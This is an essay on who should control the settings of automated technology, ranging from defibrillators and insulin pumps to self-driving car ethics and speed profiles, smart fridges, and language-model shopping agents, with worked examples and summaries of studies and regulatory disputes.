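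The objection that ICD settings need medical skill is correct about most of them. A patient cannot sensibly choose between 200 and 230 beats a minute, and Saleh and colleagues' results suggest that clinics struggle with such settings themselves. But the choice of whether to be shocked back to life while dying of cancer is different, because medical knowledge helps Jane understand what will happen if she says yes or no but does not determine which she should prefer.

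Skill is a better reason to keep the switch in the clinic. If Jane had one at home, she might use it in a panic after a painful but life-saving shock, or somebody else might use it against her. So design (c) seems right for an ICD, as long as the clinic can't use the consultation to veto her decision. The clinic should check that she understands the decision and then carry it out within a day or so.

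Pullman and Hodgkinson's *The Curious Case of the De-ICD* describes a patient who asked to have his ICD removed even though it had reportedly saved his life at least twice. His doctors warned that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. The hospital's ethics service judged him competent, yet the consultation lasted more than eight months. Some delay was reasonable because he was not dying and removal requires surgery. But staff can turn an ICD's shocks off or back on in minutes, so a hospital in this position could offer to turn them off at once and discuss the surgery afterwards.

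### From glucose reading to insulin dose

An implanted defibrillator may go years without acting, while an automated insulin pump typically makes a decision every five minutes. People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can quickly make them confused or unconscious, while too little damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years. A severe lack can kill within days.

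The loop begins with a sensor under the skin, which estimates glucose from the fluid between the cells. Software predicts where the level is heading, allows for insulin that is still working, and tells the pump to give more, less or none. Most systems need the user to announce meals, because food usually raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it. A simple version of the calculation is

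dose = (predicted glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin still working

where sensitivity is how far one unit of insulin lowers the person's glucose. Suppose the software predicts 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L), one unit lowers glucose by 45 mg/dL, and 0.8 units are still working. With a target of 110 mg/dL, the pump gives 1.2 units. With a target of 150, it gives about 0.3. Commercial systems use more elaborate methods and add safety limits, but the target has the same role in all of them.

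### Who can change the target

Makers disagree about how much choice to give users. The versions on sale in 2025 had these targets:

| System | Ordinary target, mg/dL | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tandem Control-IQ | Predicted range of 112.5 to 160 | The maker fixes it, but the user can select sleep and exercise modes |
| Medtronic MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120 | The user, from the maker's list |
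| Beta Bionics iLet | 110, 120 or 130 | The user, from the maker's list |
| Insulet Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150, in steps of 10 | The user, who can vary it by time of day |
| CamAPS FX | About 80 to 200, with a default of about 105 | The user, who can vary it by time of day |

A clinician often recommends the first setting, and a user who trusts her clinic may never revisit it. The setting is better informed than a thermostat's factory preset, but it can still go out of date. Pregnant women with type 1 diabetes, for example, need much tighter glucose control than usual, and Control-IQ's standard range is too high for them. Some Control-IQ users leave sleep mode on all day for its narrower range, which suggests that the fixed standard range does not suit everyone.

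*Real-World Evidence of Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Use in 69,902 People with Type 1 Diabetes* (Forlenza et al., 2024) used data from people's own pumps to compare users by their average glucose target. Those with a target of 110 mg/dL spent about 69 per cent of the time in the recommended range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, compared with about 61 per cent at a target of 120 and about 54 per cent at 130 or more. The difference between the first two groups is nearly two hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was around 1 per cent in all three groups.

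The users were not randomly assigned to their targets, so the apparent advantage of the lowest target may not hold for everyone. People who often have dangerous lows may choose a higher target for that reason, and those who choose 110 may manage their meals more carefully. A man who lives alone and fears passing out at night could reasonably accept more hours of high glucose for a wider margin of safety. Millar's design (c) suits this choice well, and because the choice recurs, the user needs to be able to change the target between appointments. The maker and regulators should set the limits of the list, since very low targets are dangerous for almost anyone.

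### A sensor that read too low

A well-chosen glucose target does not help if the sensor reading is wrong. In November 2025, the sensor maker Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings over long periods, which may lead a person to eat sugar or skip insulin when she needs insulin. Abbott traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. The company had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the problem, though such reports do not prove that the sensors caused the harm.

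Some automated pumps also use Libre 3 Plus sensors. If a user's true glucose level is 220 mg/dL and the sensor reports 65, the pump will stop giving insulin, and a user who checks the screen will think this is right. Her ability to override the pump is almost useless, because she is relying on the same false reading. A finger-prick test would reveal the error, but makers sell these sensors largely as a way to avoid finger pricks, and she has little reason to do one while the reading looks plausible.

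Abbott advised people to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor reading did not match their symptoms. This is sound advice, but symptoms can be vague and a sleeping child will not report them. The pump could also request a finger prick when glucose seems to stay low for hours despite little insulin and plenty of food. This would occasionally annoy users, but it would give them a reading independent of the sensor. The maker is mainly responsible for a defective sensor, and product liability law determines who pays.

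### People who build their own systems

Some people with diabetes built their own automated insulin systems before companies offered them. In 2015, Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and Ben West published OpenAPS, a free design for connecting an existing pump and sensor to a small computer that adjusts the insulin. Related projects, such as AndroidAPS and Loop, run on a phone. Users generally have to build the app from its source code, and they can set targets and limits more freely than on most commercial pumps.

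The software works well under supervision. Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 97 children and adults either to an open-source system or to a pump and sensor without automation. After 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range had risen from 61 to 71 per cent in the first group and fallen by about three percentage points in the second. Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar. The researchers supplied the equipment and supported the participants, so the trial is better evidence about the software than about the risks of assembling a system alone.

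In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against unauthorised combinations of diabetes devices after a patient's system gave repeated insulin doses in response to incorrect glucose values, causing an overdose. A company that sells a pump has to test how the parts work together and report faults to the regulator. Someone who builds her own system takes over much of that work and has to install updates, notice warnings about each component and judge whether a new feature is safe. She is also more morally responsible for her settings than a patient who accepted a clinic's default, because she chose them knowing that no regulator had approved the system.

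A patient who builds her own automated insulin system is not responsible for every fault in it. The pump's manufacturer is still responsible if the motor sticks, and so is a volunteer who publishes code he knows to be dangerous, even if the user compiled it. Doctors should not refuse to see these patients, since a clinician who reviews the settings may prevent an error even if she would not have recommended the system. The choice between approved and home-made software has also become less stark since 2023, when the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, a version of the Loop app from a non-profit organisation.

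Parents also build automated insulin systems for their children. A seven-year-old cannot weigh the risks of an unapproved pump against years of broken sleep and high glucose, so her parents have to decide for her, as they do with other treatments. They should show her clinic the settings and teach her, as she grows up, to change the glucose target herself.

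## Ethics settings and driving styles in automated cars

A glucose target mostly affects the person who wears the pump, but a car's settings can shift risk from its passengers to people outside. Since about 2014, philosophers and lawyers have debated "ethics settings", which would determine how an automated car weighs its passengers' safety against other people's when it can't protect everyone. No manufacturer sells a car with such a control, but drivers in 2026 can already choose how fast and how assertively some cars' software drives, which also affects how risk is divided between passengers and strangers.

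### Millar's tunnel and Lin's objections

In The Conversation, Jason Millar applies his argument about defibrillators to automated cars. He imagines an automated car approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar believes no answer is correct for everyone, so a manufacturer that programmed one answer into every car would be choosing arbitrarily. He thinks the passenger should decide, as a patient would, because this is an end-of-life decision for her.

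The comparison with medicine leaves out the risk to the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life, but a passenger who tells her car to protect her no matter who else is harmed also risks the child's. A carmaker that denied her this option would be protecting the child, not acting paternalistically. Millar's argument is much stronger for a passenger who would rather die than kill a child, because she gives up only her own life.

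Lin (2014), in *Here's a Terrible Idea*, cites a survey in which 44 per cent of respondents wanted a personal ethics setting and only 12 per cent wanted the manufacturer to decide, but he opposes such settings. He argues that letting customers choose might not free a manufacturer from blame. He imagines a car with a setting that saves insured drivers over uninsured ones, or rich people over poor ones. A victim could sue the manufacturer for writing an algorithm that made her a target, and for letting the owner run it. Lin sees little difference between those settings and one that puts the owner's life above the lives of five or a hundred strangers.

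The owner also takes on blame she would otherwise have escaped. People readily excuse a driver who swerves into a pedestrian by reflex, but an owner who chose that outcome at home had time to think. Lin calls the resulting harm premeditated and compares the two cases to manslaughter and murder. The comparison to murder goes too far, because the owner doesn't want anybody to die and the crash will probably never happen. She is closer to someone who knowingly takes a risk with other people's lives, which is still worse than swerving by reflex.

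Lin doubts that most owners are ready to choose. They would need to think hard about which moral code they could live with, and people disagree. In the same survey, 64 per cent would have the car kill a child to save them, and 36 per cent would not. He wants the industry to develop ethical standards, and regulators to step in if it can't or won't. Legislators could also limit carmakers' liability, as they have for vaccine makers.

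### A knob between altruism and egoism

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) defends the adjustable setting that Lin rejects and proposes a control with three positions. In the altruistic position, the car always protects people outside it, and in the egoistic position, it always protects its passengers. The impartial position gives every life equal importance, so the car chooses the option with the fewest deaths. A passenger could turn the knob before each journey, for example if she has a child on board.

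Their main argument is legal. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms someone else to escape a serious, immediate danger that she did not cause, as long as the harm is proportionate. This defence of necessity may cover a driver who hits pedestrians because swerving would kill her. A programmer is in no such danger, and Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would let him program a car to kill several people to save one. If the passenger sets the knob, the person choosing is also the person in danger, so the defence may apply. She might still have to pay damages, and her insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic setting.

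Contissa and colleagues say that when only outsiders are at risk, the car must minimise deaths whatever the knob's setting, because someone who chose in advance can't claim that she merely failed to act. But a passenger who sets the knob in her garage isn't in immediate danger. If choosing in advance means she can't claim that she merely failed to act, it is hard to see why she could still use immediate danger as an excuse.

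In a real emergency, the car would know only how likely each outcome is. The knob can allow for this with a continuous scale, on which the passenger's life has weight *x* and an outsider's has weight 1 − *x*. The car swerves when

*x* × (risk that swerving kills the passenger) < (1 − *x*) × (risk that going straight kills the outsider)

Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70 per cent, the second figure falls to 0.28 and the car goes straight, even though that is more likely to kill someone. If a passenger values her life at 99 times a stranger's, her car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare her a 2 per cent risk of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that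 the law should excuse this. They want legislators or courts to restrict passengers' freedom by limiting how selfish the setting can be, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for a knob that allows settings beyond the limit.

Even the impartial position requires a further decision about how to compare risks. In an example from Contissa and colleagues, going straight has a 90 per cent chance of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 60 per cent chance of killing each of three passers-by. A car that minimises expected deaths goes straight, because 0.9 is less than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a rule, based on John Rawls's theory of justice, that minimises the highest risk any one person faces. A car following this rule swerves, because 60 per cent is less than 90. Contissa and colleagues reject this result because someone who did not know which of the four people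 she would be has a 22.5 per cent chance of dying if the car goes straight and a 45 per cent chance if it swerves. They seem right about the example, but anyone who writes a single setting for all cars has to settle this kind of dispute.

### Two drivers and one mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller do want a single setting for all cars, one that minimises harm to everybody affected. They argue that a free choice would leave drivers less safe by their own standards. The argument is easiest to follow with two cars and invented risks of death, in deaths per million journeys:

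| | Driver B minimises harm | Driver B is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver A minimises harm** | A: 2, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 1 |
| **Driver A is selfish** | A: 1, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

If B chooses the harm-minimising setting, A can cut her own risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish one. If B chooses the selfish setting, A can cut her risk from 4 to 3 by doing the same. A therefore gains by being selfish whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both choose the selfish setting and face a risk of 3, when they could each have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither driver can lower her risk by changing her own setting alone, because that would raise it from 3 to 4.

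The same calculation applies to a whole country. If a share *s* of the other cars is selfish, a harm-minimising driver faces a risk of 2 + 2*s* and a selfish driver 1 + 2*s*. The selfish driver's risk is always lower by 1, but each additional selfish car raises the risk for everyone else. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović quotes Gogoll and Müller's conclusion that only state regulation can secure the better outcome. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning drivers to notice that others are taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish setting.

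This holds only if drivers care mostly about themselves. A driver who switches to the selfish setting gains 1, and the other driver loses 2. Anyone who gives a stranger's life more than half the weight of her own will therefore refuse to switch, whatever the others do. That corresponds to any *x* below two thirds on the Bologna scale. But there may not be many such drivers. Contissa and colleagues summarise three online surveys from June 2015, in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

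Most people in those surveys also seemed to dislike the idea of a law imposing the harm-minimising setting. If such a law put buyers off, it could lead to more deaths. Suppose people in ordinary cars face a risk of 10, people in automated cars with a mandatory setting a risk of 2, and people in automated cars with a free choice a risk of 3. Switching from an ordinary car then lowers a person's risk by 8 with the mandatory setting and by 7 with a free choice. The law saves lives overall unless it reduces the number of people in automated cars by more than an eighth.

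Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He thinks a personal setting will usually be selfish and treat strangers merely as means to the passenger's survival. Under a mandatory setting, he argues, the state uses people in the same way and also takes the decision away from them. He compares a mandatory setting to a "survival lottery", a thought experiment in which a computer picks healthy people for doctors to kill so that their organs can save others. More people would survive, but everyone would live in fear of the next draw. The comparison is rather unfair because the lottery kills people who were in no danger, while a crash setting mostly distributes a danger that already exists, though it fits better when a car swerves into a bystander.

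Bracanović would prefer cars that have no rules for choosing one life over another, but such a car must still do something in an emergency. A programmer's rule such as "brake hard and stay in the lane" puts the risk on whoever is in the lane. The rule is at least easy to understand, and pedestrians can anticipate it. It also fits the advice of a German government ethics commission, which in 2017 rejected sacrificing one person to save several. The commission's report prepared the way for Germany's 2021 Autonomous Driving Act, although *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the act's approach to such dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

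### How much depends on the setting

The two-driver game assumes that drivers choose their settings knowingly, but the thermostat studies found that most people leave a preset alone. If cars came with the harm-minimising setting and a quarter of drivers switched to the selfish one, the average risk in the game would be 2.25. This would achieve three quarters of the improvement from a compulsory setting while leaving everyone free to choose. But if makers set the default, Contissa and colleagues expect competition for buyers to push them towards protecting passengers, and most drivers would then leave their cars on the selfish setting.

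This is a good argument for having the state choose the default. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, draws on research into how the presentation of options affects choices, and defends mandated defaults with limited user control. The limits are important because if users can still choose full egoism, determined people will, and they will put strangers at greater risk. A sensible version would let passengers accept more risk than the default gives them, but not shift risk onto anyone else. It would give Millar's self-sacrificing passenger what she wants without making the other drivers in the game worse off. It would need an exception for passengers who did not choose the setting, such as a child in the back seat.

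The game also assumes that the setting makes a real difference to who dies. Suppose automated cars in some country have 1,000 serious crashes a year, and in only five of them does the software have the time and information to choose between people. Even the best setting would then affect at most five crashes. If driving slightly slower prevented one crash in a hundred, it would prevent ten a year without anyone having to decide whose life is worth more.

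### A menu as a ground for blame

The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh and his colleagues Jai Galliott and Natalia Jevglevskaja want customisable settings for a different reason. They think these settings would narrow the responsibility gap. On their account, it makes sense to look for someone responsible only when a morally significant event was controllable. There is a gap when the event was controllable but nobody had the duty to control it.

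Their example is a society that decides, on good evidence, not to require lightning rods because storms are rare. Lightning then kills people in a building whom a rod would have saved, but the builder had no duty to fit one and the lawmakers had decided reasonably. They believe automated cars could cause the same kind of death if society lets makers ignore moral questions in their designs. An ethics setting gives people control over some of these outcomes, and that control creates duties. The maker becomes responsible for providing the setting, and the user for her choice. The invention of bicycle helmets similarly created duties for manufacturers and riders.

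A new control can create a new duty, but choosing from a menu is a weak reason to blame someone. A woman who taps "protect passengers" while setting up her car controls one weight in a calculation, but not what the sensors detect or how the software estimates risk. She probably hasn't imagined the cyclist whom the car will hit three years later. If she left the default in place, her part in the cyclist's death is even smaller. A helmet is different because a cyclist understands what it does and has to put it on for every ride.

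The maker knows far more than the owner about what a setting does, because its engineers can run it through thousands of simulated crashes and count the casualties, while the owner sees only a label. If the owner had seen those results and still chosen the selfish option, she would deserve a good part of the blame. A maker that offers the option without showing her the results has mostly gained someone else to blame. Soltanzadeh and his colleagues themselves hold that people should answer for what they can control, and the maker can usually control more than the owner can.

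### Speed, distance and giving way

Fossa, who studies engineering ethics, observes that work on user autonomy in automated driving has mostly concerned crash algorithms and so has given designers only limited help. Soltanzadeh and his colleagues do mention smaller decisions, such as slowing to let another driver join a busy road. A car makes such decisions constantly, and some of them determine whether an emergency arises.

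In this example, a child steps into the road 8.5 metres ahead of an automated car in a 30 km/h zone. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 8 metres per second every second. The time saved is for a journey that includes 2 km of streets with a 30 km/h limit.

| Speed | Speed on reaching the child | Time saved over 2 km |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0 (the car just stops) | None |
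| 33 km/h | About 17 km/h | 22 seconds |
| 45 km/h | About 39 km/h | 80 seconds |

Whoever allowed the car to drive at 45 km/h made a child less safe to save the passenger a minute and twenty seconds, even though no software had to weigh one life against another. In this sense, a speed setting is an ethics setting, and it affects far more people than the tunnel case will.

Following distance is similar. At 100 km/h, a car one second behind another leaves a gap of 28 metres, and a car two seconds behind leaves 56. The shorter gap gets the passenger to her destination one second sooner. It also makes it harder for other drivers to cut in, which is probably why some people like it, but much of the risk falls on the driver in front, who had no say. Giving way matters most to people who move slowly. A car that edges forward at a crossing saves a few seconds, but an old man like Marta's father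 may hurry or turn back as a result.

The law settled part of this dispute long ago with speed limits, which are mandatory settings for human drivers. Each driver may gain by going faster, but everyone is less safe if all drivers do, which is much the same reason Gogoll and Müller give for their mandatory setting. A car maker that offers a profile above the speed limit reopens the dispute.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

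In the United States, Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver watches the road. The driver picks one of five "speed profiles", from the cautious Sloth to the aggressive Mad Max. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, Tesla first tested Mad Max in 2018 and withdrew it after a public outcry. Tesla brought it back in October 2025. In the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry, the next most aggressive profile.

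Drivers soon reported on social media that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, asked Tesla for information within days. It also said that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Shepardson, 2025). Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation into 2.9 million Teslas after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes (Claims Journal, 2025).

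The police take the same view of responsibility. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* describes how police in Parker stopped a driver in August 2026 for doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone (103 km/h instead of 72). He blamed the software, but the police replied that he was still legally responsible for operating the car safely.

That is partly fair, since he could have braked. But Tesla has removed the most obvious way to prevent this, a setting that let owners choose a maximum speed for the software. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), Tesla removed it with version 14 in 2025 and let the profiles determine both speed and style. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, calls a user-set maximum an "anti pattern", programmers' slang for a bad solution to a common problem. He wants the software to learn what the people in the car prefer.

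Many owners think that a profile should determine the car's style and leave the speed to them. Software updates also change the profiles, sometimes a lot. Some owners have complained that Standard drives too fast, while others have found that even Mad Max stays below the speed limit. An owner may therefore choose a profile in March and find that it drives differently in April, yet she still pays any fine. Soltanzadeh and his colleagues wanted responsibility to come with control, but Tesla keeps much of the control here and leaves the owner responsible. If the software learns her preferences instead, it could fail in the same way as Ines's heating program.

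Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA is reviewing a petition about Tesla's fleet of about 1,000 automated taxis. The petition's claims that the taxis speed in school zones are unproven. If they are true, the responsibility belongs to the company that operates the taxis, because nobody in the car is driving and a passenger in the back seat can hardly be at fault for the speed.

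### European limits on the margin

European regulators have put more pressure on the setting itself. Until autumn 2026, a Tesla driver in Europe could tell the software to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone or 150 km/h on a road limited to 100. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that an update cut the maximum margin to 10 per cent. The margin now also returns to zero at the start of every journey, which owners had to discover themselves because it was not in the release notes. The Dutch vehicle authority, whose approval about ten European countries recognise, confirmed in early November that it had approved the update.

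Germany's transport ministry had asked for the 10 per cent cap as a condition of supporting EU-wide approval. It also objected to the product's name. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the software is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but is still sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. The Dutch authority says the new name changes nothing about how the system works, though it may change how closely people watch the road.

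Sweden opposes allowing automated cars any margin above the speed limit. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* describes a letter in which the Swedish Transport Administration argued that letting automated systems exceed limits systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". France has refused to recognise the Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving because of speeding in towns. The vote on EU-wide approval, which requires the support of at least fifteen of the 27 member countries, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, has been postponed until December at the earliest.

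A test in Belgium, which had already approved the system, supports the critics. A pedestrian safety group found that the software exceeded the limit on 55 per cent of the 30 km/h stretches it tested, according to Lautier. Sinkewicz (2026) adds in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* that the car tried to overtake cyclists where this was illegal. The group campaigns for pedestrians and tested only around Brussels, so its percentage may not hold elsewhere, but the speeding occurred where people on foot are most at risk.

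### Speed assistance as a legal default

The European Union already has a default for speed in cars that people drive themselves. Since July 2024, every new car sold there must have intelligent speed assistance, which reads the limit from signs or a digital map. When the driver exceeds the limit, the system warns her or reduces the engine's power, depending on the model. She can override it by pressing the accelerator, or she can switch it off, but it must turn back on the next time she starts the car.

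The reset is the clever part of this rule because a driver who makes three journeys a day has to switch the system off about 1,100 times a year to be rid of it, whereas a permanent setting would need one tap. The weekly thermostat resets in the Delaware dormitories showed that restoring a default can have a real effect. But if the system keeps misreading signs and beeping at careful drivers, they will learn to switch it off out of habit.

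What the law achieves depends largely on how often drivers switch the system off. If they do so on 20 per cent of journeys, it can still help on the other 80 per cent. If they do so on 80 per cent, most of the benefit is lost, probably more than 80 per cent of it, because people who like to drive fast have the most reason to switch it off. Regulators should therefore collect this figure from manufacturers and publish it by model, so that a reaction to a badly designed warning isn't mistaken for public dislike of speed limits. Drivers can come to accept such a system, as most did in the Tilburg trial.

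Tesla's European speed margin now works in nearly the same way as speed assistance, since it starts each journey at zero and the driver has to raise it. But the case for letting her raise it is weaker, because setting a 10 per cent margin lets the software speed for the whole journey, including past schools. A driver who overrides speed assistance is watching the road and choosing her speed from moment to moment.

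The best argument for letting automated cars slightly exceed the speed limit is that a car driving exactly at the limit can annoy the drivers behind it and provoke dangerous overtaking. That is a reasonable worry on a motorway, but a poor reason to drive at 33 km/h in a street where children play. A driver who briefly needs to go faster, for example to get clear of a skidding lorry, can press the accelerator. The software should keep to the limit, and the menu should offer only driving profiles that are at least as gentle as the law requires.

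## Appliances and assistants that buy things

Amazon's Dash button was a small plastic device that people kept near the washing machine or coffee maker to reorder one household product. The owner chose the product once in an app, and each press then sent Amazon an order over the home's Wi-Fi. The button cost €4.99 in Germany, which Amazon deducted from later purchases (Becker 2019, *Verbot von Amazon Dash-Button*). It was less autonomous than a fridge that reorders milk by itself, because a person still had to press it. But it led a German court to rule on what a buyer must know when an order goes out.

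### What the button left out

A regional consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, brought the case over Amazon's Dash button and won at first instance in March 2018. It complained in *Amazons Dash Button bricht Gesetze auf Knopfdruck* (2018) that buyers learned too little about the goods and their price. The Munich appeal court agreed in January 2019. The headnotes of its ruling, *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (OLG München, 2019), list two breaches of German law. A button that places a paid order online must carry words such as "order with obligation to pay", and the Dash button did not. The seller must also show the main features of the goods and the total price immediately before the order.

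The court also struck out two of Amazon's terms. One allowed the price, taxes, delivery cost and seller to change between orders, and the other let Amazon send a substitute if the product was out of stock. Associated Press' *Court orders Amazon to end Wi-Fi button purchases in Germany* (2019) reports that even the brand could change, but the substitution clause in the headnotes covers only goods of the same type and brand, for example in a slightly different size.

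In Amazon's defence, customers could cancel free of charge in the app within 15 minutes, as svlaw.at notes, and somebody who has bought the same detergent ten times hardly needs a description of it. She does need the price, which may have changed since her last order. A court in Vienna found similar faults in a case brought by the Austrian consumer association VKI, and its ruling became final when Amazon dropped its appeal. VKI (2021) adds that customers did not receive the required information about their right to withdraw from the purchase.

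### From a low-stock reading to an order

Marta's fridge orders milk without anybody pressing anything. Suppose that she and her father drink a litre a day, delivery takes two days, and the fridge keeps one litre in reserve. It then orders when

stock ≤ daily use × delivery time + reserve = 1 × 2 + 1 = 3 litres

The fridge learned how much milk the household used each day, but the maker chose how much to keep in reserve. A larger reserve protects against a late delivery, but more milk goes sour.

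The fridge then fills in the order. It guesses the brand from what Marta bought last time. It picks the seller from shops that have a contract with the fridge's maker, and the seller sets the price, which may differ from last week's. The fridge orders six cartons because the maker's software is designed to order about a week's supply. Marta set none of these rules, although she could probably change most of them in the app. If she has never opened those settings, she has authorised a purchase whose seller, price and quantity were decided by other people.

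### What a commission does to the choice

The main ethical problem is that the maker may earn money from a choice that it makes for Marta. Suppose the supermarket charges €1.60 a carton and pays the maker a commission of 10 per cent, or 16 cents. The shop downstairs charges €1.20, delivers on the same terms and pays nothing. Let *k* be the number of euros of Marta's money that the software will give up to earn its maker one euro. It picks the supermarket when

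*k* × 0.16 > 0.40, or *k* > 2.5

A fridge with that *k* would strongly favour its maker's commission. But if the supermarket were only 5 cents more expensive, any *k* above about 0.31 would be enough. Commissions therefore influence the choice most when the options are nearly equal, which is also when the owner is least likely to notice. A ranking system that the maker tunes to raise its revenue will behave as though it had a *k*, even if no engineer wrote one into the program, just as a thermostat's threshold implies a value for an old man's discomfort.

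The sums are small for each carton but add up over the life of a fridge. At a litre a day, Marta overpays by €146 a year and the maker collects about €58.

### Should a shopping assistant be loyal?

The law often expects a human agent to be loyal. Someone who hires a broker to buy a house can generally expect him to look for a good deal for her, and to tell her if the seller is paying him too, because she has handed over a decision she can't easily check. That reason applies at least as strongly to the fridge, since Marta never sees the shops it rejected. A duty of loyalty would require the fridge to choose in Marta's interests, and would forbid hidden payments that could affect the choice.

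Spoken assistants make comparison even harder because they usually read out only one or two offers. De Conca argues in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons* that some of voice assistants' standard replies and prompts amount to deceptive design, including a known trick that prevents people from comparing prices.

A duty of loyalty to the user makes sense for a device that chooses among sellers, or one whose maker presents it as the user's assistant. It doesn't extend to every device that sells things. Shoppers don't expect a supermarket's app to recommend a rival, and people who bought a Dash button knew that it ordered from Amazon.

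One objection is that commissions let makers sell devices cheaply. Dash buttons were practically free to anyone who used them, and a family that cannot afford a €900 fridge may be glad of an €800 one whose maker earns the rest later from commissions. The objection has some force when the seller pays the commission out of its own profit and the customer pays no more. It fails for Marta, who overpays by €730 over five years while the maker earns €292. Even if the maker took the whole €292 off the price of the fridge, she would be €438 worse off. A maker could charge every shop the same fee per order so that it gained nothing by preferring one shop, but it would still gain from ordering too often.

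A device's loyalty is also hard to verify. If a smart fridge picks the more expensive milk, the cause may be a commission, a delivery slot, an outdated price or a mistake. A company accused of disloyalty can always say that its software weighed quality as well as price. This is a good reason not to leave enforcement to individual customers. A regulator with access to the software can run the same choice thousands of times, changing one factor at a time.

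### What language models put in the basket

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) choose products. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight Amazon listings in two rows of four. They gave each model a picture of the page and told it to choose something suitable for a typical person and put it in the basket. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they created 500 pages, randomly assigning positions and labels and making small random changes to prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Their analysis covers between 3,756 and 3,953 choices per model.

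The table starts from a product that the model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The price row is calculated from the study's estimates, and the last row comes from a separate experiment.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Price 10 per cent lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
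| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Favoured positions | Top row, middle | Top left | Top row, right half |
| Average gain from a rewritten description | 2.7 points | 5.6 points | 4.8 points |

Position strongly affected the models' choices, although it has nothing to do with the product. By the study's estimates, if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one at the top left about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for an impartial shopper. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the middle of the top row about five times as often as one in the bottom right corner.

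A seller whose product received the "Overall Pick" label could raise its price by 65 per cent with GPT-4.1, 92 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 138 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash without losing sales. Whoever awards that label can therefore make an assistant's owner pay far more, even if the assistant's maker takes no commission. The models were less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored", so a seller who pays openly loses some sales, while one who pays a hidden commission does not.

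Sellers can also tailor product descriptions to the shopping model. Allouah and colleagues gave a second model the sales figures, had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and repeated the same 200 shopping trials. The product's share of sales did not change significantly in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and category, but rose by between 9 and 24 percentage points in the other six. The product itself was unchanged, though the new description may have contained information useful to the shopping model.

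The models also made plain mistakes. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the slightly cheaper of several otherwise identical products about 9 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the one rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7 per cent of trials. Because even an honest assistant makes such mistakes, a customer can't detect disloyalty from her own receipts. Suppose an honest assistant misses the cheapest product in 9 per cent of purchases, and one that favours its maker's partners misses it in 20 per cent. Over 20 purchases, the second would miss it four times on average, but the honest one has about a 10 per cent chance of doing at least as badly. Over 1,000 trials, the expected counts are 90 and 200, a difference too large to put down to chance.

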